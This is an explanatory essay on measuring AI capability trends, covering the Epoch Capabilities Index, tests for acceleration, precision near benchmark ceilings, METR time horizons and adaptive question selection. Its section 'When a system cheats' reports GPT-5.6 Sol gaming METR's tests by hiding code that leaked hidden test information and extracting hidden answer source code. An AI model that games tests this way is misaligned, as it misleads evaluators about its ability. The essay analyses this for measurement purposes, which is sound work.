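They tested the method on simulated data. In a typical setup, 600 systems and 30 benchmarks appear between 2020 and 2030. Ability rises steadily until the start of 2027 and then twice as fast, while new benchmarks keep getting harder at the old rate. Each system is scored on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the simulation keeps only scores between, for example, 5% and 95%. The method then has to recover the acceleration from those scores.

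When noise was moderate and every system sped up, the test detected a doubling within two to three months. Raising the noise from half to four times the baseline made the delay 4.1 times longer on average. Detection was 27% faster when all systems accelerated than when only a quarter did. Surprisingly, the size of the acceleration made little difference. The main text and the appendix list different settings for the size of the acceleration and the share of systems affected, so it is hard to tell which simulations produced these delays.

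False alarms are a bigger problem. When the simulated data contained no acceleration, the test still reported one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Suppose there is a 20% chance that progress has sped up, and the test detects 90% of real accelerations. Then only 37% of alarms would be correct. The test can support little more than the use Ho and colleagues recommend, which is to prompt further investigation.

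Those error rates also assume that benchmarks become harder at a constant pace, so they don't account for false alarms caused by a change in the kind of test.

On the real scores, the test put the break in April 2024. The slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a ratio of about 1.95. Ho and colleagues had set a threshold of 2, so by their rule they did not detect an acceleration.

### The index since 2022

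Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fits the same kind of broken line to the index. The data run from December 2021 to December 2025 and cover 149 systems, of which 17 set a record. The best-fitting break is on 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before the break and by 15.5 after it, which Epoch AI describes as a 90% acceleration (the fitted ratio is 1.85). Ho and colleagues found slopes of about 8 and 16 when converted to index points. The close match is unsurprising because both analyses use largely the same scores.

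Two lines fit better than one, by 5.2 on AIC and 3.4 on BIC. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, two lines had the lower AIC in 90% of the samples and the lower BIC in about 80%. The 90% interval for the ratio runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date from March 2023 to August 2024. A speed-up on this scale is therefore likely, but its size and date are uncertain. Epoch AI did not compare the two-line fit with smooth exponential growth.

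Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) makes that comparison with eight trend shapes, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fits each shape to the earlier results, calculates that shape's prediction errors over the next six months, then adds another observation and repeats. It does this for four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, a combined mathematics index, and an index built from WeirdML.

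The first three show acceleration. Two straight lines described them best, one for reasoning systems, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other systems. Reasoning systems started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI does not give a precise growth rate. The comparison also depends on the scale, because METR's horizons enter as logarithms, and acceleration there means faster than exponential growth in minutes.

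According to Epoch AI, the record has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since the first reasoning systems came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning systems. The table gives some of the record scores, and its last column shows the annual rate of increase since the row above.

| System | Release | Index | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | |
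| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 26 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 11 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 15 |

The largest gain came in the second half of 2024 and looks more like a jump than a change of slope. The slow period before it is fairly well supported on this scale. Even if GPT-4's score were 120.8, the bottom of its 90% interval, the rise to Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be only 7 points a year.

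The newest record is well above the line. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matches it, according to Zvi in *AI #195*. That score is 11.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5's from about five months earlier, a rise at roughly twice the usual rate. This could be the start of another acceleration, but the two scores come from different editions of the index, and Epoch's adjustment of perfect scores could also account for some of the jump. Refitting all the record holders in one edition would show how much of the jump remains.

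Assessments of individual companies also use the same scale. The website Globaia reports that METR, in an assessment dated 5 November 2026, estimated that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. The assessment's benchmark trend uses Anthropic's own version of the index. METR's figure for the trend is higher than Anthropic's, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased systems.

### When the tests follow the systems

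People usually build benchmarks to tell current systems apart. Once the leading systems get nearly everything right, developers and researchers move to harder tests that those systems can only partly solve. In the list used by Ho and colleagues, the benchmarks from before 2023 mostly cover common sense, reading and general knowledge, with some mathematics. Many of those from 2024 and 2025 involve coding, hard mathematics or operating software. Developers were training reasoning systems to improve at these skills, so the bend in the index could come partly from the change in tests.

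Suppose knowledge rises by a constant 1 unit a year and reasoning by a constant 3. Old tests depend 80% on knowledge and 20% on reasoning, while new tests have the opposite mix. Systems then gain 1.4 units a year on the old tests and 2.6 on the new ones. An analyst who joined the two series would report that progress had become 1.86 times as fast, even though neither ability had sped up.

The 2PL model can correct for this if enough systems take both kinds of test. Those systems would be 1.86 times as spread out on the new tests, so the model would give the new tests steeper slopes and the acceleration would disappear. If few systems take both, the data don't determine the slopes well, and Epoch's current model pulls them towards a common value. If the fitted slopes differed by a factor of only 1.4, the ability estimates would still show a speed-up of about a third.

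The acceleration disappears if we count each index point above 127, roughly the record when the break occurred, as 0.54 of a point. Benchmarks that distinguish only systems above 127 still have logistic curves after this rescaling, with slopes 1.85 times as steep, and the curves of benchmarks that distinguish only weaker systems don't change. Only benchmarks that distinguish systems on both sides of 127 have curves that lose their logistic shape, so only they can show whether the original spacing is better.

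ARC-AGI provides little evidence about acceleration because its expected score rises from 10% to 90% over a narrow range of index values, 135 to 156. WeirdML covers a much wider range, from 118 to 173, and is the only measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration. A single straight line predicted its results best.

This is what we would expect if the bend came from the tests, but it is weak evidence. WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning systems. It also gives a system only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on working under such limits. The agreement among the three accelerating measures is also weaker evidence than it appears. The index and the mathematics measure both join older tests to newer, harder ones, and METR's set combines separate collections of short and long tasks. All three also concentrate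 on programming and mathematics, where software can easily check answers and developers can train on the results. Epoch AI warns that progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

A change in the tests can't explain everything that happened in 2024. In Epoch AI's table, o3-mini, a small reasoning system released in January 2025, scores 141.5, while GPT-4.5, a much larger system without such reasoning, scores 137.6. They were released only a month apart, so a later set of tests doesn't account for the difference. Reasoning training evidently helped on the kinds of task in the index, but it is harder to say how much it changed the rate of progress. A useful check would be to refit the index using only benchmarks with many scores from both before and after April 2024, and then look for the break again.

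### Which conclusions survive a change of scale

The ranking of systems and the dates when systems set records stay the same on any scale that preserves order. Expected scores on a particular benchmark also stay the same, as long as the curves are adjusted to match the scale. The ratio of 1.85 and the comparison of 14 points a year with 6 do not stay the same, because the two groups of systems were mostly moving through different parts of the scale.

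Differences in time also stay the same on any scale that keeps the models in the same order, whether it uses index points, their squares or something else. In Epoch AI's table, the first model to score above DeepSeek-R1 was o1, which came out about a month before R1's release in January 2025. The first to score above Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out more than four months before K3's release in July 2026. Taking the estimates at face value, the lag grew from about one month to more than four. The intervals for K3 and GPT-5.4 Pro overlap, so the second lag is uncertain, but this uncertainty comes from the scores and not from the choice of scale.

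Lags can be compared without choosing a particular scale because both groups pass through the same levels. If one group takes ten months to get from one level to another and a second group takes five, the second is faster on every scale. The overall record passes each level only once, so its early and later progress cover different parts of the scale. We therefore have to name the unit when we say that the record has accelerated. It probably accelerated in 2024 when measured in index points, given Epoch's logistic curves and choice of tests. METR's horizons, which are measured in human time, also began to double faster, and that claim doesn't assume that equal gains in minutes are equal gains in ability.

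## How precisely the strongest systems can be placed

The newest points on a trend line belong to systems that score near 100% on most of the benchmarks that placed their predecessors. The logistic curve shows how much precision this costs. If p is the expected score, a the benchmark's slope and θ the system's ability, then

dp/dθ = a·p·(1 − p).

To estimate how far a small error in the score shifts the ability estimate, divide the error by the change in score per unit of ability. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At an expected score of 50%, one more index point adds 5.25 percentage points to the score, so an error of one percentage point shifts the ability estimate by about 0.2 index points. At 99%, one more index point adds only 0.2 percentage points, and the same error shifts the estimate by about 5 index points.

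| Expected score | Shift from a one-point error in the score | Standard error with 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 95% | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 4.8 | 4.8 |

The last column grows more slowly because chance errors in the score get smaller near the ceiling. With n independent questions, the standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p)/n), so the standard error of the ability is 1/(a√(n·p(1 − p))). As the score goes from 50% to 99%, the standard error of the ability rises fivefold, while the shift in ability from a fixed score error rises 25-fold. Errors from faults such as a wrong answer key or a changed harness don't shrink near the ceiling. They can easily move a score of 99% by a whole point, and more questions won't average them out.

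### Why a few hard benchmarks do most of the work

Statisticians measure the precision of an estimate by its information, which is 1 divided by the squared standard error. Information from independent scores adds up. With the noise formula in Epoch's Bayesian model, where σ_b is the benchmark's noise, one benchmark supplies roughly

a²·p(1 − p) / (4σ_b²).

Suppose a new top-ranked model is tested on twelve benchmarks, all with a slope of 0.1 and noise of 0.1, and is expected to score 98% on ten of them and 50% on the other two. If we know the difficulties exactly, the two hard benchmarks provide 72% of the information about the model's position. The standard error is 2.4 index points with all twelve benchmarks, 2.8 with only the two hard ones and 4.5 with only the ten easy ones.

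The steeper a benchmark is, the faster its scores become uninformative as ability rises past its difficulty. If ARC-AGI and WeirdML are equally noisy, an ARC-AGI score is seven times as informative as a WeirdML score for a system near 145 on the index. By 174, where Claude Fable 5.2 stands, the WeirdML score is about five times as informative as the ARC-AGI score.

Epoch's rule that a model needs four scores between 0.1 and 0.9 to be included makes sense, because a score at either limit still supplies 36% of the information it would supply at 0.5. But a leading model's scores outside that range may add very little, even if it has twenty of them.

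### Benchmarks that no system has solved

This assumes that the difficulty of the hard benchmarks is known. When every system fails a new benchmark, its difficulty is poorly determined, because very different curves predict almost the same low scores. In an invented example, one curve has a slope of 0.2 and a difficulty of 180, and another has a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty of 195.

| Ability | Expected score, difficulty 180 | Expected score, difficulty 195 |
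|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| 155 | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| 160 | 1.8% | 2.9% |
| 165 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 180 | 50% | 18% |

If the strongest system so far has an ability of 165, the two curves differ by at most about one percentage point on the available scores, which is too small to detect through ordinary noise. If a new system then scores 50%, its ability is 180 on the first curve and 195 on the second. That gap is about a year of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year.

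Ho and colleagues think their fit somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because most scores on them lie on the flat part of the curve. They also report much larger uncertainties for these difficulties. Having most scores on the flat part explains the larger uncertainties better than it explains why the estimates would be too high rather than too low. A fitted slope that is too shallow would explain both, as in the example. This can happen when there is too little information in the scores to determine the slope, so a penalty or partial pooling sets it instead.

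A joint fit partly corrects the problem once stronger systems arrive, because their scores on other benchmarks help to estimate the new benchmark's difficulty. Until then, the position of the first system to do well on a hard benchmark is uncertain. Two such systems are easier to compare if both take the same benchmark, because its difficulty cancels out, although the estimated gap between them still depends on its slope.

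### METR's ceiling

METR's time horizons avoid this problem by basing each task's difficulty on how long humans take to do it, but METR still needs tasks of the right length. The journalist Timothy B. Lee explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that METR brackets a system between easier tasks that it can solve and harder ones that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so the results put only a weak upper limit on its horizon. The estimate was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The upper limit is 5.5 times the estimate, while the estimate is 2.4 times the lower limit.

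METR reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for the early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, citing The Decoder, gives the 95% interval as 8.5 to 55 hours. That interval spans 2.7 doublings, or about 11 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. The interval for Opus 4.6 spans about 15 months.

Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take people 16 hours or more, and none takes over 30. The upper limits of 55 and 66 hours are therefore extrapolations along the logistic curve.

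Five tasks are very few for estimating a horizon. If the estimate depended only on five tasks of equal length, and the curve had a slope of 0.6 (roughly that of Opus 4.6), passing three tasks instead of two would multiply the horizon by almost four.

METR builds its intervals by resampling families of tasks, then tasks within each family, then attempts. Some resamples contain none of the five longest tasks. If those five came from three of the suite's roughly 80 families, about 5% of resamples would omit them all. Resampling is a reasonable way to measure how much the result depends on the existing tasks, but it can't add tasks that the suite lacks.

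Re-estimating horizons on a changed task suite is one check on the intervals. In January 2026, METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 systems using a larger set of tasks and new evaluation software. According to METR's release note for Time Horizon 1.1 (2026), the new values generally fell within the old intervals. This is encouraging, though wide intervals and the many tasks shared by the two suites make the check easier to pass.

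The intervals also assume that the shape of the curve is correct. In its analysis of modelling assumptions, METR tried eleven alternatives, including curves with thicker tails and methods that assume no particular curve. The 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 across reasonable methods, and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. Most of the 50% estimates were lower than the published one. METR thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than the choice of method.

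### When a system cheats

The scoring rule can matter more than either. METR (2026) began to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public system it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a system exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

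According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated the cheating. The higher value is about 24 times the lower, or 4.6 doublings. METR considered none of the values a reliable measure of the system's ability, but it did not think GPT-5.6 Sol was far ahead of other leading systems.

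A hypothetical example shows how moderate cheating can have such a large effect. A system attempts each of several 16-hour tasks six times. On each task, it passes honestly twice, fails honestly twice and cheats twice. The slope is again 0.6.

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate | Implied horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 33% | 5 hours |
| Leave out | 50% | 16 hours |
| Count as success | 67% | 51 hours |

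None of the three rules is obviously the right way to measure ability. Counting cheating as success gives credit for work the system didn't do. Counting it as failure assumes the system couldn't have solved the task honestly, though it may have found a shortcut first. Leaving out attempts that involved cheating is fair only if the system cheats equally often on tasks it could and couldn't solve. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining attempts make it look too strong.

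This uncertainty differs from sampling error. A hundred more tasks with the same pattern would narrow the interval around each of the three horizons but leave the horizons just as far apart. METR's resampling starts after every attempt has been scored, so its intervals don't account for the choice of scoring rule or for mistakes in detecting cheating. Those mistakes are hard to rule out. According to METR's tracker, software and people flag suspicious attempts, and several reviewers then decide whether to change the scores.

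METR adds that prompt wording can affect how often a system cheats. Publishing a separate interval for each scoring rule would show the problem better than choosing one rule. The best remedy is to fix the environments and rerun the affected tasks, although a new environment may have new bugs.

### Longer tasks and graded results

METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results on tasks related to AI research. According to its full title, these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones.

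*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's finding that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, well above the 16 hours at which the earlier suite became unreliable.

Longer tasks raise the ceiling, but their lengths are harder to establish. Few people will spend several weeks on a timed test, so the lengths are more likely to be estimated, and METR has found estimates less accurate than timed attempts. If the estimates for the longest tasks are far off, especially if the errors all go in one direction, adding more tasks won't place a leading system's horizon precisely.

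Another option is to replace pass or fail with a graded result. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI system and a human would achieve the same improvement. METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. The score has no 100% ceiling because further gains in speed are usually possible.

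Six AI systems started from a record set in March 2026 and could each spend up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise.

The graded result separates the two newer systems from the two older ones but doesn't clearly separate the newer two. Its scale is also uncertain because it relies on METR's estimate that people spend about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. METR based that figure on interviews with two contributors and an AI system's estimates. Results from a single competition are also weak evidence about other kinds of research. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used a constrained version of the speedrun as one of five tasks, alongside a test of conceptual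 argument.

### Choosing questions to suit the system

When a benchmark does contain suitable questions, an evaluator can get more precision from the same number of answers by choosing them well. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, adapt a method from computerised school examinations. They first fit a 2PL model to single questions, using results from 102 language models. They then test a new system one question at a time:

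1. Estimate the system's ability from its answers so far.
2. Find the unused question with the most information at that ability, a²·p(1 − p).
3. Ask it, update the estimate and repeat until the budget runs out.

A question with slope a provides the most information, a²/4, when its difficulty equals the system's ability. Question A has a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0, and question B has a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 2. For a system with an ability of 0, A provides 0.25 and B provides 0.07. For a system with an ability of 1, A provides 0.20 and B provides 0.42. The stronger system therefore gets the harder question, even though its ability is still below that question's difficulty.

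Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on six language models at many points during training, using six benchmarks. They used two measures, and lower is better for both. The first, rank error, is the average distance between a system's rank predicted from one benchmark and its actual rank on another benchmark of the same ability. The second is how much the results jumped between successive points in training, relative to the total gain.

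| Method | Rank error, 10 questions | Rank error, 500 questions | Jumps, 10 questions | Jumps, 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions, accuracy | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| Random questions, 2PL ability | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Chosen questions, 2PL ability | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

Much of the improvement in ranking comes from replacing accuracy with estimated ability. Choosing the questions helps mainly by reducing the jumps. With 500 questions, it still halves them but hardly affects the rank error.

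The method also avoids most faulty questions, because these tend to have low slopes. A test of 100 MMLU questions chosen this way contained 0.01 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.75 in a random selection. An evaluator can stop once the standard error is small enough. On HellaSwag, a common-sense test, one model needed about 20 questions early in training and more than 80 midway through.

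These are substantial gains, but Hofmann and colleagues obtained them on fairly small models in training, for which the benchmarks had questions of suitable difficulty. If a system is three units above the hardest question and all slopes are 1, that question supplies only 18% of the information that a question matched to the system's ability would, so the evaluator would need about 5.5 times as many questions for the same precision. In METR's earlier suite, a method of this kind would quickly use up the five longest tasks and have to go back to shorter ones.

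A second limit, which Hofmann and colleagues point out, is that questions none of the 102 models answered correctly all get effectively the same maximum difficulty. A stronger system soon reaches those questions, and the fitted model doesn't separate the hard ones from the nearly impossible ones. Refitting with newer systems would separate them if some of those systems get some of the questions right.

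### What a general index can miss

A system's position on a general index can be precise and still be a poor guide to its ability in one domain. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised systems may get low index values despite being very capable in their own field. Suppose a system has taken twelve equally informative benchmarks, two of which test cybersecurity. If the next version improves by 12 index points on those two and not on the rest, its general index value rises by only 2, which is as much as index values move between editions anyway. The interval describes only the uncertainty in the overall position, so it doesn't show how much the system's abilities vary across domains.

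The general index can also overstate a system's ability in a domain. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam converts index values into 80% time horizons, counting every five points as one doubling. He compares these with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on work inside their own companies. At OpenAI, AI systems succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes, after Naam adjusted the figure upward for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. At Google, the figure was about 9 minutes. The converted horizons were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

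Part of that gap probably comes from whose time the task lengths measure. If internal task lengths reflect staff who know the code, the 5- to 18-fold difference in completion time between contractors and maintainers could alone reduce a 33-fold gap to between two-fold and seven-fold. The conversion also extrapolates a relation from METR's task suite to stronger systems and messier work. The comparison casts more doubt on reading an index value as hours of real research than on using the index to summarize benchmark scores.

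Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than such conversions predict. METR, in its assessment of Anthropic, found faster growth on the company's own version of the index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the rate since October 2025 as 1.9 times the earlier one (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The two findings concern different companies, so they don't contradict each other. Even a well-measured rise in a general index doesn't establish how fast systems are improving at research.

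Some of METR's November tasks depend on research judgement. In one, AI systems designed new evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, systems were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The first result shows a weakness that a week-long time horizon on software tasks would not reveal. But if the task were scored only on usefulness, every system would get zero, and the scores would not show which system was closest to succeeding.
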